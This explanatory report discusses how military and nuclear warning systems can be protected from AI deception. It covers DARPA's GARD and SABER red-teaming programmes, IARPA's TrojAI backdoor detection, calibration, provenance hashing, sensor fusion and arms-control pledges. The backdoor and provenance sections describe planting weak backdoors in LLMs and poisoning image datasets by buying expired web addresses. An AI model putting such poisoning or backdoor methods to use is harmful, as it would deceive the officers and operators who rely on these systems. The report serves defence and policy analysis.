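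The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to look for defences that work against broad categories of attack. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the programme was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024 and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, the public results include a toolbox of attacks and defences for developers, a testbed called Armory and a set of photographs of physical patches.

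These are useful, but they are mostly equipment for building and testing defences. In the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, described a game of cat and mouse. He did not expect any one defence to stay perfect, but hoped that shared tools would spread each new one quickly. The tests also had gaps. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) notes that GARD's seventh evaluation added patches to images digitally, without rendering them inside the simulated scene, where weather and nearby objects change how a patch looks.

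Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that even the simple problem of defending against small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They expect LLMs to be harder to defend, because an attacker can write almost anything and researchers lack a clear measure of success.

### Testing by hostile teams

A red team plays the enemy and attacks a system to find its weaknesses. DARPA started a programme called SABER to build a red team for military AI, because researchers had tried most attacks only in laboratories or simulations. DARPA's *SABER* page concludes that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

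Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's SABER program, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. SABER plans to attack self-driving ground vehicles in a series of exercises, then do the same with drones. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) told bidders that the red team would have to consider effects on several sensors. That requirement brings the work closer to the problem of faking a missile attack than most laboratory research.

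SABER has not published any results and does not cover warning centres. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract for the programme in May 2026, so the work may well continue into 2028. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes red-team attacks on AI in nuclear command systems, and separate trials with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The operator trials would be valuable because most published tests measure the model alone.

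A red team can find weaknesses in a warning system but can't show that none remain. An opponent that has an effective way to deceive the system has a strong reason to save it for a war.

### Looking for backdoors

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they don't contain its trigger. In 2020 IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, began a programme called TrojAI to look for backdoors in finished models. Inspecting the finished model suits an agency that buys its models and never sees the training data.

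*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main methods for detecting trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's internal numbers, and is fast but gets worse as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It needs much more computing but did better on large models.

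In one round of tests on LLMs, the best detectors from four teams separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly, but every backdoor in that round worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, the worst one did roughly as well as guessing. That second set had only 12 models, and in an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection. Still, a deceiver could plant a weak backdoor on purpose, and one that works a fifth of the time might be enough against software that reads thousands of intercepted messages.

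Backdoor detectors flag some clean models, because the accidental shortcuts these models learn can look like backdoors. Suppose one model in 200 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoors but also flags 5 per cent of clean models. Only about one flagged model in 12 would have a backdoor.

Reese and colleagues write that removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem, so the safest response is to discard the model. They also report that TrojAI covered models with more than seven billion parameters only partly or not at all, and today's leading models are much larger.

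### Confidence scores that match accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the identifications it makes with 90 per cent confidence are correct. The Air Force's target-recognition program was badly calibrated.

Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and that a simple correction fixes much of the problem. Developers divide the model's raw scores by a single number, which they choose using a separate set of labelled examples. This adjusts the model's confidence without changing its answers.

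Calibration is reliable only for data that resemble the examples used to fit it. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration got worse as test data moved further from the training data. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks held up best. If those predictions differ, the input may be unfamiliar, and an officer could take that as a reason to look more closely. But an opponent can design an adversarial example that produces a wrong answer with high confidence, so calibration mainly protects against accidental errors.

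### Records of where data came from

A digital signature can show that a picture came from a particular satellite and that nobody has altered it since. The satellite's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and a change to even one pixel makes the check fail.

A valid signature doesn't show whether the scene was genuine. If a satellite photographs an inflatable launcher, the picture still gets a valid signature. The signing equipment can also have faults. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates behind its photo-signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture it had not taken. A missing signature is also weak evidence of forgery until most authentic pictures are signed.

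Hashes can also protect training data. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses, and the pictures at those addresses can change. Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that someone could have gained control of 0.01 per cent of one such collection for about $60 by buying expired addresses. If the list includes a hash for each picture, developers can reject any that have changed, although they will also lose pictures that a website has merely resized. A hash doesn't protect against material that was already false when developers collected it, so they also need to record who supplied each item and be able to retrain the model without any one supplier's items.

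### Keeping two sensors separate

The two-sensor rule is probably still the best protection against a faked missile attack, but feeding both sensors into one model can weaken it even if nobody tampers with either sensor. A single blind spot or backdoor in the model can then affect how it interprets both feeds. If the model has also learned that satellite and radar usually agree, a strong signal from one may lead it to classify noise in the other as a faint missile.

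A combined score can hide disagreement between sensors. Suppose the satellite's signal is 1,000 times as likely if there is a missile as if there isn't, while the radar's is only half as likely, which counts slightly against the warning. Multiplying the two gives a score of 500. If each signal were instead 22 times as likely if there is a missile, the score would be nearly the same, at 484, even though both sensors would support the warning.

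Different teams could build a classifier for each sensor, using different training data, and officers could see both results before they are combined. However, a fused model, which combines data from both sensors, can find faint objects that neither sensor would detect alone. A warning centre could therefore use fusion to find and track objects, and keep the separate classifiers for confirming an attack.

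### Do structured methods help analysts?

Heuer designed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to counter the biases he had described. An analyst lists every plausible explanation, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. The analyst can include deception by an opponent as one of the explanations, and note how much money and effort each piece of evidence would take to fake. False radio traffic needs only a few operators, while moving real divisions and sending them perishable supplies is expensive. In January 2022 American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine, which was harder to explain as a bluff than tanks alone.

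Trials of the method have been disappointing. Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but only among people with no experience of intelligence work. In 2018 Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem for which the researchers could calculate the right probabilities. Analysts who had just learned the method were better at judging how useful information was, but their final answers were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used no particular method.

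Simple arithmetic did much more, cutting the average error by 61 per cent. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts. Training in probability also seems to help a little. Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that about an hour of training made volunteers' forecasts of world events 6 to 11 per cent more accurate over four years of tournaments.

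None of these trials included an opponent who planted evidence, and averaging would not help if all the analysts had read the same forgery.

Tracing each claim to its source deals with that problem more directly. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Most of the evidence came from one informant, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA could not question until 2004. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already warned that another of the sources was a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his reports, and they stayed in use. Software could do this bookkeeping well by counting how many original sources support a claim, however many reports repeat it, and flagging every assessment that relies on a discredited source. An opponent could respond by inventing several sources that appear independent, as Britain did in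 1944, but that takes more work.

### "Flash" before "launch"

In 1983, Petrov's screen showed the words "launch" and "missile strike", and the system reported the highest level of confidence, although the satellite had detected only a bright light. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) suggest in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the alert should have read "flash", because that was what the sensor had measured. The officer would then have to work out what caused the flash, and would know that this was a judgement.

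The proposal seems sensible, but no published trial has tested it on warning crews. Horowitz and colleagues accept that the extra step has drawbacks. Interpreting a flash takes time, and a tired officer may do it worse than the software would. A display could show the measurement first and the software's interpretation second: "five bright points near the edge of the sunlit Earth, nothing on radar, possible launch." This would help with honest errors and classifier mistakes, but much less if an opponent had faked the flash.

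Wording also offers limited protection if crews learn to trust the machine. In the 2003 Iraq war, crews of the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, although a person made the final decision to fire each time. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

Intelligence reports need a similar distinction between evidence and inference. The chatbot's report on the Chinese ship looked like any other, so one step is to label machine-drafted text and keep the label when someone copies the text into another document. Such labels will be less informative as machines draft more of the reports. Marking which claims a person has checked against the original evidence would be more useful.

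Agencies could also slow the response to a report, for example by requiring someone outside the team that wrote it to read the original evidence before any forces move. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting where one panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis because it leaves room for diplomacy. Delay is practical for reports of preparations, but much less so for missile warning.

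### The cost of suspicion

Analysts can become too suspicious. In 1964 the CIA came to believe that Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who had defected to the United States, was a Soviet plant. It held him for more than three years, mostly in solitary confinement. The agency later decided that he was a genuine defector, and most historians agree.

It is reasonable to discount evidence in proportion to how easily an opponent could fake it, but not to ignore everything that could be fake. Suppose an analyst watches for three signs of an attack. Radio traffic and vehicle movements are easy to fake, and each appears before 80 per cent of real attacks. A build-up of fuel and field hospitals is hard to fake and appears before 60 per cent of real attacks. When no attack is coming, the opponent fakes both easy signs together 20 per cent of the time. Otherwise, each sign appears by chance 10 per cent of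 the time.

| When the analyst gives a warning | Real attacks missed | False warnings when no attack is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three signs appear | 17% | 22% |
| The hard-to-fake sign appears, whatever the others show | 40% | 10% |
| The hard-to-fake sign and at least one other appear | 42% | 4% |

Ignoring the two easy signs halves the false warnings but more than doubles the missed attacks. The third rule misses only slightly more attacks than the second and gives far fewer false warnings, so signs that an opponent could fake are still useful as supporting evidence. An opponent who learned of either of the stricter rules could also hide the fuel and the hospitals, and the analyst would never give a warning.

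A state with a secure second-strike force can adopt the stricter rules more easily than one without. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that Chinese officials, who doubted that their forces would survive a surprise attack, worried more about missing one than about false alarms. A state in that position would find it hard to adopt either rule, even if it had good reasons to suspect a trick.

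## Have states agreed not to interfere with each other's warning systems?

No agreement in force plainly forbids a nuclear power from jamming, hacking or deceiving another's missile-warning system. The United States and Russia still have to tell each other about certain dangerous events. Until February 2026, they also had to avoid interfering with each other's monitoring satellites.

### What survives from the Cold War

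The United States and the Soviet Union came closest to addressing interference with warning systems in a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. It requires each side to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no expiry date and still applies.

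This requires states to report interference but does not forbid them to interfere. A government might also hesitate to send the report, because if the other side is responsible, it would learn from the report that its interference is working.

Arms control treaties went further by barring each side from interfering with the other's "national technical means of verification", meaning the satellites, radars and other equipment that a state uses to check compliance from a distance. They also barred concealment that would defeat such checks. At least one missile treaty with these rules was in force from 1972 until 5 February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired.

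The rules against interference protected treaty verification but not warning of attack. A state could probably have claimed protection for a warning satellite while it observed a missile test flight, but the treaty text published by the U.S. Department of State, *New START* (2010), never mentions warning. It also exempts "cover or concealment practices" at missile bases from its ban on concealment, so a crew could still park its launcher under a roof.

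New START, which has lapsed, also had a provision on ambiguous situations. If a state thought its actions might look threatening, it had to do something to reassure the other side, such as announcing in advance that it was raising the readiness of its forces. That could have helped prevent the spiral of alerts described earlier.

### Launch notices and a centre that never opened

The most successful of the old agreements is a short one from 1988 on missile launches. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area before firing a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice is valid for four days. For a submarine launch, the notice only has to name a sea or one quarter of an ocean as the launch area, which keeps the submarine's position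 secret. Either side can leave the agreement with 12 months' notice.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow exchange notices. Their staff test the line between them every two hours and can send messages that no treaty requires (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, 2023).

Both sides seem to be keeping to the launch agreement, which did not depend on New START. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) infer this partly because neither side has accused the other of a breach, which is weak evidence because compliance records are mostly confidential. But Russia did notify the United States before it fired a new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. Under a 1989 agreement that also remains in force, each side announces one major bomber exercise a year at least 14 days ahead.

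A more ambitious plan, for a joint centre in Moscow, failed. After the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, the United States and Russia agreed to share warning data, and in June 2000 they signed a memorandum to set up the centre. Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians would have worked there around the clock, exchanging the time, place, direction and general type of launches that their own systems detected, including some launches by other countries. They would also have warned each other about falling spacecraft that might interfere with a sensor.

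The centre never opened. The governments argued about funding, taxes and legal liability, and Russia objected to American missile defences in Europe. They gave up after Russia violated another missile treaty. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last and that broad, intrusive ones tend to fail.

### What states have promised about AI

Governments have made several commitments about AI and nuclear weapons since 2022, some in writing and some only in officials' accounts of a meeting.

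| Commitment | Form | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Published national policy | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| France and Britain | Published national policies | Human control of actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions |
| United States and China, November 2024 | Written statements after a summit | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
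| US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 | Law, as a statement of policy | Human action in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Resolution, not legally binding | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems |
| United States and China, September 2026 | Separate written announcements | Talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
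| United States and China, November 2026 | An American official's account | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI |

The American law is weaker than a ban. A separate bill, introduced in 2023, would have barred federal funding for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

China's position has become vaguer since 2024. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) notes that a Chinese policy paper of November 2025 went back to promising human control of "relevant weapon systems", without saying that these include nuclear ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), it is also unclear whether either government has acted on the 2024 statement.

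The UN resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that no state with nuclear weapons voted for it. The United States voted against it, even though it had already promised much of what the resolution demands in its own policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links that vote to general American hostility to international controls on AI.

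The talks announced in September 2026 may not cover nuclear weapons. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese government wrote of "AI incidents". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or mentions nuclear warning. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

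The November commitment is the hardest to assess. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

### A human can decide on false evidence

Most of these commitments concern who makes the decision and barely address the information that person receives. Petrov's bunker would have satisfied them in 1983 because a human judged the alarm. The 2026 plan to board the Chinese ship would also have satisfied them, because people drew it up, approved it and called it off. An opponent who poisons a model or forges a document still leaves the decision to a human, because the deception depends on a human believing it.

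The word "informing" in the American, British and French policies comes closest to addressing this. It presumably means a person must assess a warning before it reaches the president or prime minister. But an officer who reads only a model's score, with no separate view of the satellite and radar data, still counts as a human in the loop.

In the preamble to its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly expresses concern about "exploitation or intrusion" and "misleading outputs", but the resolution's numbered demands are all about human control. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that states had not even defined which actions a human must oversee.

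The law of war does not generally prohibit deceiving an enemy's warning systems either. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions expressly permits ruses, and gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. It forbids perfidy, which means abusing an enemy's respect for the law to kill, injure or capture, for instance by pretending to surrender. Using a plywood launcher or a false radar echo involves no false claim to legal protection, so it is a ruse. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military manual also allows ruses.

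A ruse must still follow other rules, such as those protecting civilians, and a faked nuclear attack could lead to enormous civilian harm. But no rule specifically covers nuclear warning systems. The law of war also applies only during armed conflict, and an opponent would probably plant a backdoor years before one began.

### A pledge to leave warning systems alone

Nuclear powers could promise not to attack, jam, hack or feed false data to each other's warning systems. In 2021 James Acton and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposed something similar for space, with keep-out zones around important high-altitude satellites.

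Such a pledge would be easier to verify for some methods of interference than for others. Telescopes and radars can track a spacecraft that comes too close to a warning satellite. Operators usually notice jamming and can often locate its source, although they can miss gradual jamming, as they did in 1942. Hacking is much harder to police, because an intruder who only wants to read the data looks much like one preparing to change it, and a poisoned model can behave normally until its trigger appears. The pledge would therefore be hardest to verify for the methods that machine learning has made more important.

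States also have reasons to refuse such an agreement. The satellites that warn of a launch can help missile defences aim, so China or Russia might want to blind them to make sure its retaliation got through. The same satellites detect short-range missiles in conventional wars, so an enemy would gain a lot by disabling the satellites.

Another obstacle is that a state using nets and decoys to protect its mobile missiles could not promise to stop deceiving sensors in general. A narrower pledge could forbid only faking signs of an attack and interfering with the systems that detect missiles in flight, so hiding launchers would remain legal. New START similarly banned some concealment but exempted cover at missile bases.

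The narrow version would leave strategic warning mostly unprotected. An analyst can learn from a photograph of an empty garrison that an attack may be coming, and a targeter can learn from the same photograph that the launchers have left. A state that hides its launchers from the targeter therefore also hides them from the analyst.

A pledge not to interfere with warning systems would mostly forbid what few governments want to do, since making a nuclear-armed rival believe it is under attack is extremely dangerous. It could still be worth having because it would give intelligence services a clear instruction to stay out of certain networks, which would rule out some versions of Conti's plan to poison Chinese and Russian military AI. A government that found an intruder would also have an agreed basis for demanding an explanation. The pledge would not bind militants or states that had not signed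 it.

### Sharing records of false alarms

Warning centres could exchange records of sunlight, falling debris and other things that have caused false detections. Classifiers need these examples, and no country has seen all of them. A state could check some of the records it receives against its own, because two countries' satellites will often have observed the same launch or re-entry.

The records would be sensitive, though. A list of what has fooled a sensor would show other states how to fool it again and how faint a signal it can detect. False records could also poison the receiving state's classifier. States could reduce both risks by exchanging the time, place and suspected cause of each event without the raw data. That would help officers investigating an odd signal but would be much less useful for training.

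Sharing data live, as the Moscow centre would have done, has a different weakness. American staff could not have relied on a Russian report that no Russian launch had been detected, because Russia would have reported the same thing if it were attacking. The centre would have been more useful for launches by other countries, where neither side had an obvious reason to lie.

### Wider launch notices

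Launch notices are the easiest of the three to verify. A state with warning satellites can detect the launch itself and compare it with the notice. A notice is also of little use as cover for an attack, because it includes an impact area, and radar will show within minutes if the missile is heading somewhere else.

Under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement begun in 2002, the 145 member states are expected to announce missile and space launches. China, Pakistan and North Korea are not members. India and Pakistan have a separate agreement on ballistic missile tests, but it does not cover cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan, and according to Alberque and colleagues, it did not use its hotlines to tell Pakistan.

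China is the most important holdout. It told the United States and several other countries before it tested a long-range missile over the Pacific in September 2024, but reportedly gave the United States little notice of a submarine missile test on 6 July 2026. The next month 41 governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of all such launches. The Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) argues that notices do not constrain any country's military development or operational needs.

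China has some grounds for being reluctant to give the United States notice of its missile launches. A day's warning would let the United States position ships and aircraft to record the test, which Alberque and colleagues think is one reason for China's reluctance. Regular notices could also reveal how China tests its mobile missiles, which depend on secrecy. But China has accepted limited notices before, in a 2009 agreement with Russia that covers only launches toward the other country and lets each side leave out two a year. An agreement with the United States could have similar exceptions, or adopt the 1988 rule that notice of a submarine missile launch need only name the quarter of the ocean it will come from.

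Wider notices would make the remaining unannounced launches more suspicious. Suppose a country detects 20 unannounced launches a year, and new agreements cut that to one. An unannounced launch would then be about 20 times as likely to be an attack, because there would be fewer innocent ones. If a notice failed to reach the radar crew, as Norway's did in 1995, officers would have more reason to be alarmed. The agreements would therefore need a reliable way to get each notice to the crew, and a number to call when one seemed to be missing.

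The United States has proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, notify each other of launches, but in May 2026 the State Department said the idea had "not yet gained consensus". On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders declared in Shenzhen that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The declaration gives no timetable, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).
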